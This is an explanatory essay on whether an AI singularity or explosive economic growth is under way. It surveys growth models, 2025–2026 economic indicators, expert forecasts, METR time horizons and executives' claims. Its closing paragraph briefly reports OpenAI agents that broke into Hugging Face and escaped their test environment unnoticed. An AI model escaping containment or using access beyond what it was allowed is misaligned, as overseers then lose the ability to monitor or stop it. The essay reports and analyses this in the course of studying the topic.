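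Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. They imagine AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics, or finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. This separation is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because programming is both a large industry and a research skill. A narrow system might also discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples while in use, which could remove the shortage of practical data and suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

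### The case for explosive growth

Economists who take explosive growth seriously usually start by assuming AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of such transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

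A simple example makes this more plausible. Suppose a machine worker and its equipment cost $100,000 and produce $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest half of that, each machine pays for a quarter of another one every year, and the economy grows by 25 per cent. If research then halves the cost of a machine, growth rises to 50 per cent. Owners can't do this today because they can't manufacture people to operate the equipment they buy. Hanson adds that the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. Once most workers were computers, the cost of adding a worker would fall just as quickly.

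Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They give three reasons to expect an acceleration. First, investment could expand the AI workforce, and a larger workforce would produce more ideas as well as more goods. Second, this workforce could expand very quickly. Third, rapid automation would itself bring a large jump in output. They also consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they call explosive growth plausible rather than probable, and say high confidence in it is unwarranted. They are unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would matter, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how quickly automation would happen.

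Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* compares many models of this kind. They distinguish AI that lets capital replicate itself, which usually raises growth and lowers labour's share of income, from AI that lets capital improve itself, which speeds growth up further. They think sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. They draw this conclusion from the models' assumptions, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the review largely leaves out the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, Trammell wrote that the macroeconomic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

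The results of these models depend heavily on whether machines do all tasks or only most of them. Nordhaus points out that an aircraft crew's productivity doubles when one pilot does the work of two, but becomes infinite when a drone needs no pilot. If machines did every task except one, slow growth in that task could still limit the growth of the whole economy, as care work does in the example.

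Physical resources might also limit growth. Nordhaus answers that technology can reduce the need for them, and calculates that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case, because physics allows engineers to store and process a bit of information with very little material. People's need for food and living space can't shrink in the same way, so the argument is much more convincing for an economy that consists mostly of information.

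### Nordhaus's tests in 2025 and 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 measures, including three of Nordhaus's tests. It rates each by how unusual the latest figures are compared with what the years before 2020 would suggest. In the July 2026 update, two measures gave strong evidence of an approaching transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

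*Productivity growth* was neutral, whether the lab measured output per hour or also allowed for capital. That conflicts with *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), according to which productivity growth doubled in 2025. Optimists believe that measured productivity suffers for years while businesses reorganize around a new technology, and that a "harvest phase" follows. One good year is too short to confirm this, since productivity figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them. A permanent doubling, from 1.5 to 3 per cent a year, would make people much richer over a few decades but would still leave growth far below Nordhaus's 20 per cent.

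Capital's share of income received a strong rating, but the lab describes it as the continuation of an old trend. The lab's method assumes each trend stays flat at its 2010 level, so a series that was already rising can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. The same applies to the strong rating for software and research as a share of business assets. Both results fit Nordhaus's model, as they did in 2015, but they don't show that AI has changed anything.

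The evidence on *information capital* is mixed. Computers and similar equipment have only recently regained the share of business equipment that they had in the early 2000s. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because it expects each unit of capital to produce more, not less, in an explosive economy. Instead, one of the lab's own measures traces the money spent on a product through the whole supply chain and calculates the share that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could make the product, and all the machines behind it, without human labour. For electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of the self-replicating machines that the explosive-growth models require.

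Investors expect much more than these figures show. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the largest American technology companies' spending plans make sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That forecast covers only one sector and could be wrong. Inflation-adjusted interest rates have also risen enough for the lab to upgrade them from neutral to mild evidence. Rates rise when people save less because they expect to be much richer, but heavy government borrowing also raises them.

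Many Americans use generative AI, but it is involved in only a small share of working hours. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that usage in the United States rose from about 30 per cent at the end of 2024 to 36 per cent a year later, while only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI every day. The share of working hours that involved it rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. If AI made people a third faster during those hours, this increase in use would have raised total output by about 0.5 per cent. Economists might notice a gain of that size in the productivity figures, but it is far from explosive growth.

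In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half of 1 per cent a year. They may overlook small savings of time, and they can't foresee the effects of much more capable systems. But if AI were already transforming most businesses, far more executives would have seen some effect.

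In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as electricity and the car, changed life more than computers have. American growth slowed after 1970 despite the spread of computers, and he sees no trace of a coming singularity in the economic data. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are largely consistent with his view of the record so far. Hanson likewise found little sign that world growth had been accelerating between 1950 and 2003. He still expects a sudden jump, because there was also little warning before farming and industry transformed growth.

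## Disputed dates and how past forecasts fared

People have predicted dates for machine intelligence since the 1960s, although a jump that comes without warning is hard to date. The best-known predictions are about different events, and some do not include a clear test of whether the event has happened.

| Prediction | What was to happen | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
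| Moravec, 1988 | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Impossible to judge |
| Vinge, 1993 | The ability to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Impossible to judge |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence itself | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | By 2040, then by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
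| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, when people and computers essentially merge | 2045 | Open |

The machine Good predicted did not arrive, but he gave it only better than even odds, so one miss is weak evidence against his forecast. Moravec's first date, 2010, was mainly about hardware. Nobody knows how much computing a human-level mind needs, so a fast enough computer may have existed by then without a suitable program to run on it. If he meant that machines would be intelligent by 2010, he was wrong, and in 1998 he moved that date to 2040.

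Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* points out. That forecast is hard to disprove because he predicted only that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist, and they could exist without anyone having used them. His other forecast is easier to test. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves about four years. Kurzweil repeated both of his own dates in 2024.

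*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes four informal polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. It is too early to judge that forecast. According to Electrek (2026), Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for human-level AI, would arrive by 2025, and he moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended without it.

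### Current forecasts and what they forecast

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about these dates since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned a panel of AI experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on questions of every kind. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, about 1,800 people had answered each of the two questions below by late July.

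| Who was forecasting | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a few set tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI: one system passes harder tests, including a longer conversation test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
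| Superforecasters | AI outdoes nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| The institute's experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Every occupation could be automated | 2098 |

The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. A 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 under that assumption is therefore about a 40 per cent chance overall, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only after 2050.

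A fourth group gives much earlier dates. In a Cybernews poll of 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, 22 per cent said AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the definition of AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That standard is easier to meet than outdoing nine in ten professionals everywhere. The poll is small, but it suggests that Kurzweil and his critics may still disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

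### Definitions and beliefs

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. The gap makes little sense if the researchers had settled views, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes longer than building the technology. But AI Impacts asked when every occupation *could* be automated, not when employers would automate it. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Some respondents may think a job involves more than its separate tasks, or may find the phrase "every occupation" more daunting.

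People also disagree when given the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for AI experts and 2037 for the public. These differences of two to nine years must come from beliefs about AI. They are much smaller than the 56-year difference that a change of wording produced among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

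Some of those beliefs are about feedback. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in speed, so that two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 had. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI did month-long research projects better than people. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists' was already higher. Even in those scenarios, most of these forecasters doubted that progress would triple in speed.

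Beliefs about feedback also affect how far apart the dates in a forecast should be. Someone who expects a self-sustaining loop should expect superhuman AI soon after AI takes over research. Kurzweil leaves 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, and Moravec leaves ten between human-level AI and intelligence far beyond it. Both intervals are too long to fit a forecast of an explosion within months.

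AI researchers' forecasts have changed a lot. The table shows the years by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change of definition can't explain the fall between those years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed some minds.

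Respondents gave the latest answers before Anthropic released its first coding agent, so the answers are less current than their publication date suggests. Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations produced a response, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. It found its respondents among people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

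### METR's time horizons

METR, which later assessed Anthropic's pace, measures what AI can do by how long the same work takes people. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a one-hour task, since the hour is how long a person would take.

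Horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for the leading models of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Most later estimates are around four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the UK's AI Security Institute found 4.2 months at the tougher standard of 80 per cent success.

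Naam mentions a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, in line with the later estimates.

The next table extends METR's shortest and longest doubling times from a 12-hour horizon in early February 2026.

| Length of task at 50 per cent success | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
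|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The two forecasts differ by only six months for week-long tasks but by more than two years for year-long ones. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks tasks of 100 hours are plausible by the end of 2026. That would require task length to double about every 108 days, which is closer to the faster trend. None of these dates marks the full automation of research, because a system that fails half the time still needs someone to notice the failures.

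The horizon is shorter if 80 per cent success is required. METR puts the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80 per cent horizon at about 3 hours. At 4.2 months per doubling, the 80 per cent horizon would take about ten months to grow from 3 hours to 16.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results give too little information about the task length at which it would fail half the time. The estimate then depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve, and a few tasks can shift it by hours. In March 2026, a correction to METR's method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, a small change equal to about a third of a doubling. Errors at the top of the range could be much larger. Unless METR adds longer tasks, nobody will be able to check Cotra's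 figure of 100 hours.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, towards the end of the survey, METR added Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours, which matched the public's forecast and was close to the other two.

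The forecasters were a little unlucky, because the model already had the ability when METR tested it in March, before anyone answered the question. But their longer forecasts also look slow. If the horizon rose from 1.5 hours to eight by the middle of 2030, it would double only about every 21 months. Even the superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling about every 11 months. Shortages of computing power or useful training data could cause such a slowdown, but there is no sign of one in the recent trend. The institute itself has concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

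In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model (adjust it with further training). By spring 2026, AI systems could already do some of the work of fine-tuning. The Decoder reports that the best systems reached about half the human score on PostTrainBench, which tests this work.

### AI 2027, which ran ahead of events

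In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. According to Naam, the leading systems in the scenario can complete 80 per cent of 11-hour coding tasks by July 2026. The best comparable measurement is three hours, for Mythos Preview.

How far ahead of events this was depends on the yardstick.

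- If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months after METR tested Mythos Preview in March, it would reach 11 hours around November 2026. The scenario would then be about four months early.
- Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, and about 11 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That makes the scenario about two months early.
- Eleven hours is 44 times the 15-minute horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks. If that horizon also doubled every 4.2 months, the scenario would be about two years early.

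Naam considers the third comparison a reason not to call the scenario "on track". *AI 2040*, a related project, disagrees, saying that events are following *AI 2027* even more closely than its team had expected. The benchmark comparison is fairer to the original forecast, which was about coding tasks. But the scenario's most important claim is that AI will take over research, and OpenAI's tasks are more relevant to that claim, even though they differ from METR's.

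Jack Clark's forecast of AI research with no human involvement has a similar weakness. He puts the chance at 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The Decoder describes his case as resting mainly on benchmarks. On one that uses real problems from GitHub, the success rate rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Progress on such tests has been faster than many forecasts, but a coding test doesn't measure research judgement.

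### What researchers think of the explosion argument

Few surveys cover the intelligence explosion itself. In one that appeared in 2017, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences considered the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. They rated the chance that this argument was "broadly correct".

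| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Exactly half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being correct. The result predates large language models, so it is of historical interest, but it shows that the idea already had support well outside the small group who wrote about the singularity.

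Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), and 20 counted such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This isn't evidence that support rose from 50 per cent to 92, because the interviewers asked whether an explosion could happen, not whether it was likely, and 25 prominent researchers are not a random sample. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which might make them better informed, but they have also chosen to work on the technology and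 often own shares in their companies.

In the Cybernews poll, 26 per cent of researchers said recursive self-improvement already existed and another 21 per cent expected it within two years. The poll described it as a system that helps to make a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. What counts as little involvement is a matter of judgement, so respondents who agreed on the facts could still have given different answers.

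### Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026, several executives who had been predicting the singularity announced that it was under way. Sam Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A year earlier, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had argued that the change would be gradual and that people would come to treat each new ability as routine. He now describes a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

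That claim relies only on the weakest definition, in which technology is improving quickly and speeding up its own progress. Many people who reject the singularity would accept that this is happening. But Hofstadter's objection to Kurzweil's "knee", that a smooth exponential has no point at which anything begins, applies here too, so by this definition someone could have made the same announcement in 1990.

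Musk made a stronger claim in January, when he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". LaPresse (2026) reports that he meant the moment when AI accelerates past human intelligence, and that his AI company, xAI, had just closed a $20 billion funding round. Weeks later, he said Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) describes bots there discussing how to automate phones and one complaining about its human.

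Musk's definition requires AI that surpasses people generally, and his evidence falls short of that. In July he wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997 without surpassing people generally. Also, no one can tell that a change is irreversible until someone has seriously tried to reverse it.

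Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, date the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. Patrick Collison opened a company event on 29 April by calling it "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). Stripe repeated the claim in a letter to investors in August. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, explain that the company meant a major turning point in long-term trends. In the letter, Stripe concedes that the word is vague and perhaps overused, as Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports, and points to a sharp rise in the rate of new company formation.

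This definition is economic and doesn't require superhuman machines or a self-sustaining loop. Economists could check it against official counts of new businesses. Stripe's own figures are less convincing, because the company serves an unusual part of the economy. Nearly nine in ten of the companies on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI businesses use its services, and the share of its revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies has more than doubled in a year. A surge in new businesses would also fall far short of Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent annual growth.

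Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October that "the singularity is here" and that convincing evidence had appeared during the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he reasons that AI has begun to contribute to research in mathematics, physics and biology, and that the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, which allow people to build more capable AI.

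His claim requires only that this loop has started. There is good evidence that it has, at least within AI research, where METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. But if the singularity requires a self-sustaining loop, the same evidence counts against his claim, because METR's range implies a loop strength below 1.

Clark's economic figures are also modest for a singularity. He cited an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is about 9 per cent growth a year, less than half of Nordhaus's threshold, and Clark admitted that even this "sounds absurd", according to TVN24's Polish report, *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*. He also said that AI remained under human control, so he can't mean a singularity in the usual sense of progress that has escaped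 that control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, placing humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has properly defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. People have not merged with computers, no machine surpasses every person at everything, as Good's hypothetical machine would, and companies can still switch their systems off. Marcus is right about the first two, but he is too quick to dismiss executives who did explain what they meant, however loosely. The Collisons' version could turn out to be correct.

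Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, applies a different test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, AI would set its own goals and could sustain itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. But, as with Stross's argument, a feedback loop doesn't need machines with aims of their own. Being able to shut a system down also helps only if someone knows what it is doing, and no one at OpenAI had noticed the agents escape their test environment.
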